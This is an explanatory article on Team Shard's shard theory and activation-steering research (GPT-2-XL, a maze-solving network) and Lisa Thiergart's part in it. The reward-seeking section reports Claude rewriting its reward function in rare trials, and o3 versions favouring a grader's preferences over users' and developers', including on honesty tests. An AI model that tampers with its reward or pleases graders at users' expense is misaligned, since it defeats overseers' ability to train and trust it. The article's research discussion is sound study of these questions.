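# Lisa Thiergart and Team Shard: shard theory and activation steering in the SERI MATS programme

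## What was Team Shard, and what did Lisa Thiergart do in it?

Lisa Thiergart is a computer scientist who works on AI security and governance. She joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, in summer 2023 and founded its technical governance team in February 2024, according to MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart*. She then worked on AI security as a senior director at the Institute for Security and Technology, and is now chief executive of Security Level 5, which she founded to help AI laboratories withstand attacks by states, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*.

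In early 2023, Thiergart spent some months in Team Shard, a small research group around Alex Turner. The group worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It started from shard theory, a view Turner and Quintin Pope had developed in 2022, which holds that a trained system has many values that different situations switch on. The group changed the numbers inside a neural network while it ran and observed how its behaviour changed, a technique called activation steering. Its best-known work is a May 2023 post on steering GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019. Thiergart wrote the post with four others, and her biographies since then have listed activation steering as her contribution from those months.

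### The programme and its cohorts

Team Shard recruited through SERI MATS, the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran jointly with a sister organisation in Berkeley. The programme, now called MATS, pairs newcomers ("scholars") with established researchers ("mentors"). *SERI MATS Program*, the organisers' call for applications to the Winter 2022 cohort, lists seventeen mentors, including Turner, Pope and the independent researcher John Wentworth. Each research agenda had its own stream, with selection questions that the organisers warned could be quite hard.

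Successful applicants began with six weeks of part-time remote training from 7 November 2022. Some then went to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research, from 3 January to 24 February 2023, where they met their mentor for an hour or two a week. A few could stay for another two months. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered stipends of $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the Berkeley phase. Mentors chose the first research direction, but the organisers expected scholars to find their own after that, because the programme was meant to produce independent alignment researchers.

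Team Shard predates this cohort and existed by August 2022. It was formally part of Wentworth's stream, but in practice it was a loose collective with friends across the Berkeley alignment scene. Its core within the programme was three people, including Pope and Michael Einhorn. They wanted to write up the theory and register its predictions in advance, then test them on game-playing agents. One plan was to put an agent trained to collect coins in CoinRun, a platform game, in unfamiliar levels and see whether it pursued only coins or also other things that had appeared alongside coins in training.

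Turner switched from theory to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing about theory online. He first worked as a mentor in the Winter 2022 cohort, which included Thiergart as a scholar. This cohort is also called "MATS 3.0" because it was the programme's third. Some biographies date it to 2023, when its research phase took place. The group published its first results, on a network that solves mazes, that spring, and the GPT-2-XL post followed in May.

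Thiergart was in the third round of MATS, according to both the newer version of MATS's biography, *Lisa Thiergart*, and the profile of the same title from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is a doctoral affiliate. An older version of the MATS biography describes the Summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, as though she had belonged to it. She could not have been in it, because the GPT-2-XL post came out before that summer, and by summer she was starting at MIRI.

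### What the team was changing

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. The maze network, which moves a mouse through a maze in search of cheese, takes a picture of the maze as input. The picture is 64 pixels by 64 with three colour values per pixel, or a little over twelve thousand numbers. These go through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, then passes its results to the next, and the last layer produces a score for every possible move.

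The layers multiply by numbers called weights, and this network has about 3.5 million of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every maze. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with the picture, for example when the cheese moves two squares to the left. One complete run of the calculation, from picture to scores, is called a forward pass.

The mouse was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network acts and sometimes receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained the maze network before Turner's group studied it, gave a reward of +1 for reaching the cheese. This training produces a policy, a rule that turns the agent's observations into probabilities of actions. The policy has no memory, so at every square it does a new forward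 pass on the current picture.

GPT-2-XL has the same components on a larger scale, with about 1.5 billion weights, but it was trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large amount of ordinary text. Each token of the input has its own column of 1,600 activations, which the network's 48 layers read and update in turn. An intervention on a language model therefore happens at a particular position in the text as well as at a particular layer. Thiergart's work involved interventions of this kind.

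The intervention is simple arithmetic. In a post on the maze network, Turner gives a toy example with only two activations. They are (1, 3) for a maze with cheese and (0, 2) for the same maze without it. The difference, (1, 1), is a steering vector. Researchers can add it to the activations in a later forward pass, or subtract it, and let the rest of the calculation run as usual. This involves no retraining or other change to the weights. With GPT-2-XL, the two inputs are short pieces of text, such as "Love" and "Hate".

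### Thiergart's share of the work

The GPT-2-XL post ends with a note on who did what. Turner led the team, had the idea for activation addition, designed many of the experiments and wrote much of the text. Monte MacDiarmid did most of the quantitative work, David Udell the technical writing and the sample outputs, and Ulisse Mini the computing infrastructure. Thiergart had the idea of varying the position at which the vector is added, programmed that feature, and ran and wrote up the experiment on it. She also worked on the theory of how and why the method works.

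A steering vector is usually shorter than the text it steers, so it can be added at different positions. A vector made from the word "wedding" covers two columns of activations, one for a marker that opens every input and one for the word itself, while the prompt in the experiment, "I went up to my friend and said", has eight words. Until then the team had always lined the vector up with the front of the prompt, though the method didn't require it. Thiergart's version could put it at the front, in the middle or at the end. The test was to generate 100 continuations for each placement and count the wedding words. Placement affected both the strength of the steering and the grammar of the result.

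This research is modest and well defined, and it is clearly hers. Her theoretical work is much harder to trace. The post discusses at some length why adding activations might work, but it credits no particular explanation to her and attributes several of its bolder conjectures to Turner. One line in a list of contributions is not enough evidence to treat those conjectures as her views.

She had a smaller part in the maze work. The mouse had trained on mazes with the cheese always somewhere near the top-right corner, and it often headed for that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Turner later found a vector that strengthened this tendency. He writes that he produced the results himself, with the help of a crucial observation by Peli Grietzer, another scholar. He also credits Thiergart with an independent analysis of the mouse's preference for the corner and with an earlier, unsuccessful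 search for such a vector. Turner had also looked for further vectors in January and failed. In the same post he names Mini, Grietzer and MacDiarmid as his MATS 3.0 team and thanks Thiergart separately for feedback, which suggests that the group's membership was loosely defined, or that she was more involved in its work on language models.

The author lists of the two later papers are consistent with this. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does not include Thiergart among its six authors, though Turner thanked her for helping to set up the project and handle its funding. She is second of seven authors on the paper that grew out of the GPT-2-XL post (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues).

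### How she and others describe the stream

Thiergart describes her experience in a short testimonial on the page where Turner and Alex Cloud invite applications to the stream. (Cloud, a former scholar, became its co-mentor in the seventh round.) She writes that Team Shard "helped me break into the AI safety world" and built up her connections and understanding of how research works and which areas deserve attention. She adds that Turner encouraged her to take her own ideas seriously and develop them. She calls the difference it made "life-changing".

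Recruiting pages select for favourable testimonials, so this is weak evidence about the stream's quality. It is better evidence about what she valued in it, which was the training. She doesn't mention shard theory or steering vectors. What she says about her ideas fits the positional experiment, a scholar's own suggestion that quickly became code and then a published result. It also fits the group's habits. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first long post on the mouse, says that they run fast experiments and have little patience for literature reviews or "fancy theory" when they could be trying something.

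Thiergart's biographies focus on activation steering but describe her role in it differently. The most recent MATS biography calls her a mentee who "helped pioneer" the technique. MIRI says she was an empirical researcher under Turner when "they pioneered" it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that she pioneered it with Turner. The MATS wording fits best with the contributions note, which credits the original idea to Turner alone.

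Turner and the programme make larger claims for the stream than Thiergart does. Turner and Cloud list pioneering steering vectors for language models first in its research record, and they name Thiergart first among the mentees who went on to influential jobs. MATS's *Team Shard* describes a stream that creates "qualitatively new methods and fields of inquiry" and hopes to give shard theory a mathematical basis. It also credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors. Turner and the programme make this last claim, which matters a good deal for whether the experiments support the theory, but Thiergart has not made it in any of these places.

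Thiergart does not seem to have given a fuller public account of those months. The published summary of her talk from the same year, *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, does not mention the stream. In the talk, she discussed whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) and the lack of safeguards at the leading laboratories, and said that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

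In January 2023, while the cohort was in Berkeley, sixteen researchers held a two-hour workshop to list ways in which tools for reading or influencing the brain might help with alignment. The write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, was posted under Thiergart's account name, lisathiergart, on 22 May, the same month as the GPT-2-XL post. Two of its ideas relate to Team Shard's work. One of its six groups of proposals is to study how humans form values, so that AI systems might form theirs in a similar way. It also suggests that researchers could use recordings of brain activity to define human values and then insert these into models by "activation engineering", a term that Turner's team had only just coined.

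Neither point shows what Thiergart thought. The write-up opens with a disclaimer that it may not represent the view of any single participant or author. Its only example under value formation is a proposal to look for innate structures behind moral reasoning, whereas shard theory starts from what a system learns through reinforcement.

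## What does shard theory say a value is?

In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that some situations activate and others do not. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the idea in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July of that year. They contrasted it with earlier writing on AI risk, in which people tended to ask what the goal of an advanced AI would be. Turner says he has never heard a good reason to frame the question that way.

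The main essay defines a shard of value as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Turner later restated the theory in three steps. First, a network turns its input into intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Second, circuits that influence decisions specialise on those abstractions, so a language model might learn to write more cheerfully whenever its car abstraction is active. Third, these circuits are the shards, and all the shards active at the time jointly determine behaviour.

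Pope described human values in more psychological terms in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment. He said that people's values show partly in which plans occur to them and partly in how they rank those plans. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks of firefighters bringing her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people also think first of whatever is easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that values are mostly the tendencies that people endorse in themselves and in each other. People want to go on being good people, for example, but they wouldn't mind a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python. This kind of endorsement requires the ability to reflect on oneself. The mouse in the maze lacks that ability, so for the mouse "value" can only mean an influence on its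 moves.

### How reinforcement forms a shard

Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the joke-teller's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to see the friend or to tell the joke. Finding which thoughts to strengthen is called credit assignment. After many such occasions, the person has a lasting inclination towards friendship that becomes active in similar situations. The example comes from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher.

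In shard theory, genes supply the reward circuitry and the learning process, and people get most of their complex values from experience. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are highly heritable. If he is right, his objection weakens the theory's account of people more than its account of neural networks, which start out much closer to blank.

In a neural network, strengthening means changing the weights. Turner had in mind a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest of them, the change to a weight *w* after an action is

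Δ*w* = η × *R* × ∂ log π(*a* | *s*) / ∂*w*

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and η is a small constant. The last factor measures how much a small change in the weight would have altered the probability of that action. It is close to zero for weights in inactive circuits, so a reward for reaching the cheese mostly changes the circuits that were active on the way there. Turner adds that updates probably follow concepts the learner already has. For example, a person who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

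### The friend in sight

Turner uses the theory to explain why people care more about those they can see. For someone with a friend called Bill, most of the occasions that strengthened the circuits for helping Bill happened when Bill was in the room. Seeing Bill is more like those occasions than thinking of him is, so it activates the circuits more strongly.

Shards could combine by adding to the scores of different actions. Each active circuit adds to the score of an action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests this kind of competition in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022). Suppose Bill needs help moving house and the person is tired. In this example, with invented numbers, tiredness adds 1 to the score for staying at home. The friendship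 circuit adds 2 to the score for helping if Bill is at the door, but 0.5 if he only sends a text message. The chance of helping is then about 73% in the first case and 38% in the second, although Bill needs the help just as much.

An agent with one fixed utility function would rate the possible outcomes and choose the best. If the outcomes for Bill and for itself are the same, it would make the same choice whether or not Bill is in sight. One could add a term to the utility function for whether Bill is in sight, and with enough such terms a utility function can fit any behaviour, but one would have to see the behaviour before writing the function. Shard theory derives the difference in behaviour from the agent's history of reinforcement.

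This example illustrates the theory better than it confirms it, because seeing Bill also shows the person how badly he needs help, and a bias towards people nearby could be partly inborn.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Reward appears in the formula above only as a multiplier. It sets the size and direction of the change to the weights, and the policy doesn't usually receive it as an input. Turner concludes that reward shapes an agent's circuits without automatically becoming what the agent wants.

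He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that pressing the button changes its weights, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If it cares about trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead, and less trash would get put away.

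One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the goal square. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who wrote a critical summary of the theory in December 2022, thinks this second point weakens as an agent trains on more kinds of task, because fewer things accompany reward in all of them, until pursuing reward directly scores best. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen goes further and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits his claim mainly to policy gradient methods and accepts that an agent built to search explicitly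 for reward would pursue it.

He has since given up part of the argument. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent would form other values before it had any concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In 2025 he considered reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary training would not by itself produce a system that tampers with its reward signal for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

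Newer evidence fits his view less well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the user or developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. In two tests of honesty, the late version's answers also depended far more on what the documents implied the grader rewarded.

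This result shows that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about what earns reward, which seemed unlikely from the story of the trash robot. It does not show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because the measure also detects a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else. A defender of shard theory could say that o3 had simply developed a shard for pleasing graders. That may be true, but if the theory can explain the result so easily, its proponents need to state clearly what it rules out.

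### What the theory predicts for a trained network

Turner listed several predictions when a reader asked what the maze work had to do with shard theory. One is that a trained agent has several goals, which different contexts activate. Evidence would count against this if a single goal predicted the agent's choices in unfamiliar situations as well as any mixture of goals did, as it would for a mouse that went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

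The theory also predicts which goal will be active, based on which past reinforcement the present situation resembles. Turner forecast that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze and look for cheese once it was there, because training had most strengthened cheese-seeking in that region. He would have been wrong if the cheese's influence on the mouse had been unrelated to its distance from the usual place. The general claim is harder to refute because it concerns resemblance in the network's own abstractions, and two mazes that look alike to a person may be very different to the network. Researchers can make the claim fit almost any result if they choose their measure of resemblance after seeing that result.

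Turner also expects the goals to consist of smaller circuits that researchers can alter separately. Millidge contrasts this with a "one-big-circuit" view, in which every reward slightly adjusts the whole network and no part can be meaningfully separated. Changing one goal would then disturb the others. The evidence he had in 2022 was mixed. In Inception V1, an image-recognition network, each later feature depended on many earlier ones, while researchers had found more independent circuits in language models. He also describes a network that first determines what to do and then computes only that action, so actions never compete. Tangled circuits would not refute the whole theory, since a network could store several situational goals in the same weights.

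The most ambitious prediction is that people can forecast an agent's goals from its reinforcement history, and so design training that produces good goals. Chan doubts this will be easy. He trained small networks on the same data for an arithmetic task, and they learned different internal solutions depending on their random starting weights. The task involved neither rewards nor goals, so the evidence is fairly indirect, but it suggests a record of the training may not be enough to predict an agent's goals.

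### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about shard theory is that it is vague. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, and a reader of Turner's maze predictions complained that Turner had not defined words like "motivations". Leon Lang, a scholar in the same MATS cohort as Thiergart, could not derive any testable predictions about trained agents from the definition alone, because it only names certain computations. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, compared the theory's picture of human learning to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which has one component for choosing moves and another for judging positions. He doubted that calling the judging component a set of shards predicts anything more than calling it a neural network does.

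Turner replied that his intuitions were informal but his forecasts about the mouse were precise enough to grade. He agreed that the theory needed more precision and said this was why he had proposed the maze project. His reply is a better defence of the forecasts than of the theory, because someone with a good feel for neural networks might make the same forecasts without the theory. Turner said that shard theory helped him throughout the project, but that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved.

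The same reader suggested that shards might just be subagents, each with its own utility function, that activate in certain contexts. Turner doesn't expect even advanced shards to have private world models that they can consult in isolation from the rest. In Chan's summary, shards by default don't plan either, and only carry out strategies learned through reinforcement. One commenter answered that the memory of juice tasting sweet is already a tiny world model, since it predicts what drinking juice will do. Turner admitted that he knew little about how advanced shards would behave. A shard for making money on the stock market, with plans spanning years, would be hard to tell from a subagent.

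Some readers also asked why a more agentic shard would not take over the others. The theory itself gives a reason to expect this. A shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from the sweet shop, so that the shard for sweets is never active, gets no more reinforcement and slowly loses influence. If this continued, the agent would end up with a single goal. Turner accepts some of this. In his account of how one might train an AI to value diamonds, the agent eventually reflects on the conflicts between its shards and settles them with a compromise that reflects the shards' relative strength. It then maximises a utility function that contains several of its earlier values. Turner's optimism about alignment depends on this outcome. He argues that an AI's mixture of values need not be perfect as long as human welfare carries weight in it, an argument that fails if the weaker values disappear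 along the way.

### Turner's retrospective and attempts at a formal theory

In October 2024 Turner wrote that shard theory was "broadly correct". He regretted not stating its claims as plain propositions, which would have been easier to criticise, and wished he had called it the "shard frame". He and Pope had underestimated how hard it would be to explain the basic intuitions, and never got far into the parts he found most interesting. He still thought the approach was productive for language models, but found the theory a less natural fit for chatbots than for agents. It is harder to say what the shards of Google's Gemini Pro would be than those of a person or a maze-solving network. "Frame" seems the better word for what existed by then, because it was a way of looking at networks that could be useful but was not precise enough to refute.

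Turner hoped to supervise work on a formal version. Jacob Drori has since sketched one that formalizes the 2022 definition phrase by phrase. He treats "computations" as directions in the space of a network's weights, and "similar reinforcement events" as clusters of similar updates (the changes that reinforcement learning makes to the weights). To find the clusters, he would train a sparse autoencoder on many updates. This network learns to rebuild each update from a few recurring patterns, and each pattern would be a shard.

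Drori offered this as an experiment for someone to try, and he expects difficulties. An update can be as large as the network itself, so storing the updates would take a lot of space and the autoencoder would be huge. The updates also may not break down into a few patterns. He takes some encouragement from a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning makes very sparse changes to language models. His definition would specify in advance how to measure resemblance, which Turner's prediction about context does not. Someone would still have to show that the patterns influence decisions as values do, since a recurring update might reflect only the format of the answers.

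Other recent work models how reinforcement favours some tendencies over others without using the word "shard". Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect what it learns, including cases where an early lead keeps growing. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, models competition between task-specific skills and reasoning about how to get reward. Success strengthens whichever the model used, and some of the gain carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it comes to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it starts out rare. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the one that practising the specific skills does nothing for reward-seeking. But the result gives Chan's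 objection a mathematical form, and Turner had allowed for something like it in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once.

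## Why would steering a network reveal its goals?

If shard theory is right, changing a network's activations should be able to change its goals. Julian Schulz, a reader of the draft quoted in the GPT-2-XL post, explains that an agent's general behaviour is stored in its weights, while its activations hold information about its current situation. A single overarching goal would be part of the general behaviour, so editing activations would not be an obvious way to alter it. But if the agent has several values that different situations switch on, its activations must hold information about which value is currently on, and editing them can switch on a different one. Schulz adds that it may be harder to steer the agent towards a goal for which it has no shard.

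This argument starts from shard theory and concludes that steering should work. Learning about goals from steering requires the reverse inference, from successful steering to shards, and that works only if steering would probably fail in a network without shards. It might succeed there too, because an agent with one fixed goal also keeps its beliefs about the situation in its activations. If someone edits those so that the agent believes the cheese is on the left, it will go left with its goal unchanged. The strength of the evidence about goals therefore depends largely on whether the team's edits changed what the mouse pursued or only what it perceived.

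### Turner's conjecture and its conditions

Turner generalised the idea into the algebraic value-editing conjecture, the claim that people can deeply change alignment-relevant properties of a model, without retraining it, by methods as simple as adding a steering vector. His example was a "niceness vector". He was ambivalent about strong versions of the claim. Early in the project he gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35% because several other vectors had failed on the mouse, and five days later he raised it to 65% after new results. In 2024 he called the conjecture his most successful prediction, based on later work with language models.

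In the GPT-2-XL post, Turner gives three conditions that would together be enough for an added vector to strongly trigger, say, a model's motivation to be helpful:

- The weights already contain circuitry for helpfulness.
- There is a direction (a fixed pattern of changes to the activations) that engages this circuitry more strongly when added, without much harm to the network's other abilities.
- There is a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction, so that researchers can find it by subtraction.

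Steering relies on circuitry the network already has, so Turner does not expect it to replace training even in the best case. He thinks a suitable direction probably exists if the network fits shard theory, and that a suitable pair of inputs probably exists if the direction does. The big problem is knowing which pair to use, because two prompts that seem to a person to differ only in helpfulness may differ in many other ways in how the network represents them.

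A vector can work even when these conditions do not hold, since it may change behaviour through some other mechanism. In a maze, researchers can at least look for that mechanism.

### The mouse at the fork

Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse on 100,000 generated mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 area, until it reached the cheese in nearly every episode. Turner's team then studied it in mazes with the cheese anywhere. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so each square has only one direct route to it, and in many mazes the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a single fork, which the team called the decision square.

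In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, but in one it headed for the top-right corner when it was only three tiles from the cheese. In a few it did neither and settled well below the top-right area. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than "cheese" and "corner".

Peli Grietzer looked for features of a maze that would predict whether the mouse got the cheese. He used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability. He fitted the model on 8,000 mazes and validated it on 2,000 others. With four distances as features, the model predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the validation mazes. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese would have been correct in 69.1% of them.

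| Distance | Coefficient, first analysis | Coefficient, later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Fork to top-right 5×5 area, straight line | +1.326 | left out |

A negative coefficient means that the mouse was less likely to get the cheese as that distance grew. Everyone expected this for the number of steps, because reinforcement learning usually counts a later reward for less. But since the mouse cannot walk through walls, an agent that cared only about how soon it would be rewarded would ignore the straight-line distance between fork and cheese. Shard reasoning predicts that closeness on the screen should matter by itself, because in training the mouse had usually been close to the cheese when reinforcement strengthened its moves towards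 it. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began.

The positive coefficient puzzled the team because it means that, other things being equal, the mouse chose the cheese more often at forks farther from the top-right area, even though such forks look less like training. One reader thought this made sense, since a distant corner should attract the mouse less, just as distant cheese does. Another warned that even the sign of a coefficient can mislead when features are strongly correlated.

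Grietzer and Turner then redid the analysis on 5,239 runs in which the mouse had a real choice. Mini and colleagues report that the step distance and the straight-line distance from fork to cheese had a correlation of 0.886, which made their effects hard to separate. The effects of three of the distances kept the same sign over 2,000 random splits of the data. Together, these three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, against a baseline of 71.4%. The puzzling effect of the fourth distance was probably a statistical artefact.

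The effect of straight-line distance from fork to cheese barely held up. Without it, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.7%, and on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer and Turner now called the evidence for it weak, and Turner wished he had not made it a headline result. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 of Langosco's networks, each trained with a different size of cheese area. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13, while the straight-line coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. They describe the findings as mostly consistent across networks, which somewhat overstates the consistency of the straight-line effect.

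### Subtracting the cheese, adding the corner

In Turner's toy example, the cheese vector was (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later reaches a square where its activations would be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1), and the forward pass continues with those values. The real vector has 32,768 numbers and comes from a layer about halfway through the network.

The team computed the vector with the mouse on its starting square and then subtracted it wherever the mouse went. On the starting square, this trivially gives the activations for a maze without cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), but it need not do so on other squares.

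Over 100 mazes, applying the cheese vector reduced the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly took the route to the corner instead. Random numbers of similar size made its moves incoherent, so the cheese vector had a more specific effect than damaging the network.

To make the corner vector, Turner edited a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right square, ran the network on both versions, and subtracted the original's activations from the edited version's. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes, and a vector made in one maze often worked in another. When he added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The team was surprised that the two changes did not interfere, since training had not prepared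 the network for such combinations. The mouse could still find its way, as Turner's condition about other abilities requires.

### The cheese-tracking channels

At this layer the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, and each grid is a coarse map of the picture. Grietzer and Turner found eleven channels with a peak at the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the peaks moved too.

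To find out whether these channels carried anything besides the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues took 200 mazes and replaced the channels' values in each with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the position, so they seem to carry a little more.

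The team then tried writing a position into the network by hand. In channel 55, where the peak over the cheese is normally about 0.6, they set one activation elsewhere to +5.5. Although this changed only one number out of 32,768, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked best near the route from the start to the top-right corner, and in some mazes it hardly worked. One team member guessed, without calculating it, that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

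Mini and colleagues scored this retargeting as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path. In 13×13 mazes the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. These scores measure the probability of a correct move at each step, not how often the mouse arrives. At 0.65 per step, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is only about 1%, though the mouse can make a wrong move and still arrive. Moving the actual cheese gave higher scores than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the team had not found.

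### Perception or motive?

The team first supposed that the cheese vector was a general motivation to get cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect. A vector taken from one maze also failed in another unless the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which is strange for a general motivation. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the mouse from seeing cheese at one location. That would explain why the vector depended on the cheese's position, and also why adding it did little, since a mouse that already sees the cheese gains little from a stronger signal.

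To check this, the team compared an unmodified mouse in a maze without cheese to a modified mouse in the same maze with cheese. If the vector only hides the cheese, the two should behave identically. The team's original post on the maze work describes the outcome inconsistently. It first says that the modified mouse does not act as if it can't see the cheese, and later that it often acts as if there were no cheese. Mini and colleagues' view is closer to the second statement. An appendix to their paper says that the subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese" at a location. The two mice behaved alike in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7. Mini and colleagues say that such exceptions occur in a few mazes, without giving a count, and they call hiding the cheese an important approximation that is "not the whole story". So the cheese vector, the team's most dramatic result on the mouse,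 is mainly evidence about perception.

By May the team had partly accepted this. In the GPT-2-XL post they suspect that one vector had adjusted an ability (seeing cheese at a location) and the other a goal (going to the corner). But the corner vector has the same problem. One reader suggested that it leaves the mouse's values alone and changes its view of the maze, so that a higher corner seems reachable. The way Turner made the vector supports this, since his two mazes differed only in whether a path led to that corner. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is and the vector raises that priority. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, but it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. The team had given up the idea of a general cheese motivation because of a very similar asymmetry.

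Channel 55 led to the same argument when a reader asked why it should count as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target and normally follows the cheese. They said that any motivation is made of steps that are not themselves motivations. That is true, but editing a belief can still have very different uses from editing a value. The reader pointed out that false beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent, because its plans would be too complicated for anyone to predict how it would act on those beliefs. The team agreed and said they were more interested in how a network's motivations are structured.

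Retargeting adds to the evidence from the cheese vector. Subtracting the vector only removes an influence, whereas editing channel 55 supplies a new target, and the rest of the network finds a route to it. This shows that the network stores the target's position separately enough for people to rewrite it, and that later layers use the stored position. That position is a goal representation in a fairly modest sense, since it encodes where the target is but not how strongly the mouse is drawn to it.

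### Could a single goal explain the mouse?

The simplest single goals don't explain the mouse's behaviour. A mouse that pursued only cheese would go to it wherever it was. The mouse also reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, which it would not have done if it pursued only the top-right area, because it would have had no reason to find the cheese once it got there.

Grietzer and Turner described a better candidate, a fixed utility function with two terms. The mouse gets some value on each turn for being near the corner and a constant amount for reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse would favour cheese that is few steps away and cheese that is near the corner, which are the two effects with good statistical support. Grietzer and Turner doubted that this would hold up in detailed predictions, but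 thought it deserved "a fair shot". The utility function would not produce the effect of straight-line distance from fork to cheese, so the case against it depends heavily on the weakest of the three findings. The steering experiments don't count much against it, because a mouse with this utility function would also follow a false signal about where the cheese was.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later student project from the ARENA training programme, examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels there act as instructions to go up, right, down or left. These instructions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5×5 area, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. The network may therefore have no competing goals, only one method of finding a route to the cheese that breaks down in unfamiliar mazes. Anyone who takes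 this view still has to explain why the method breaks down in some mazes and not in others, and shard theory is at least an attempt to explain that.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to an agent with several targets to collect. The agent chose between targets mainly by spatial gating, in which strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects things. It did not develop specialised channels. Although this network is not the mouse, the result fits poorly with Turner's expectation that an agent's goals consist of circuits that researchers can alter separately.

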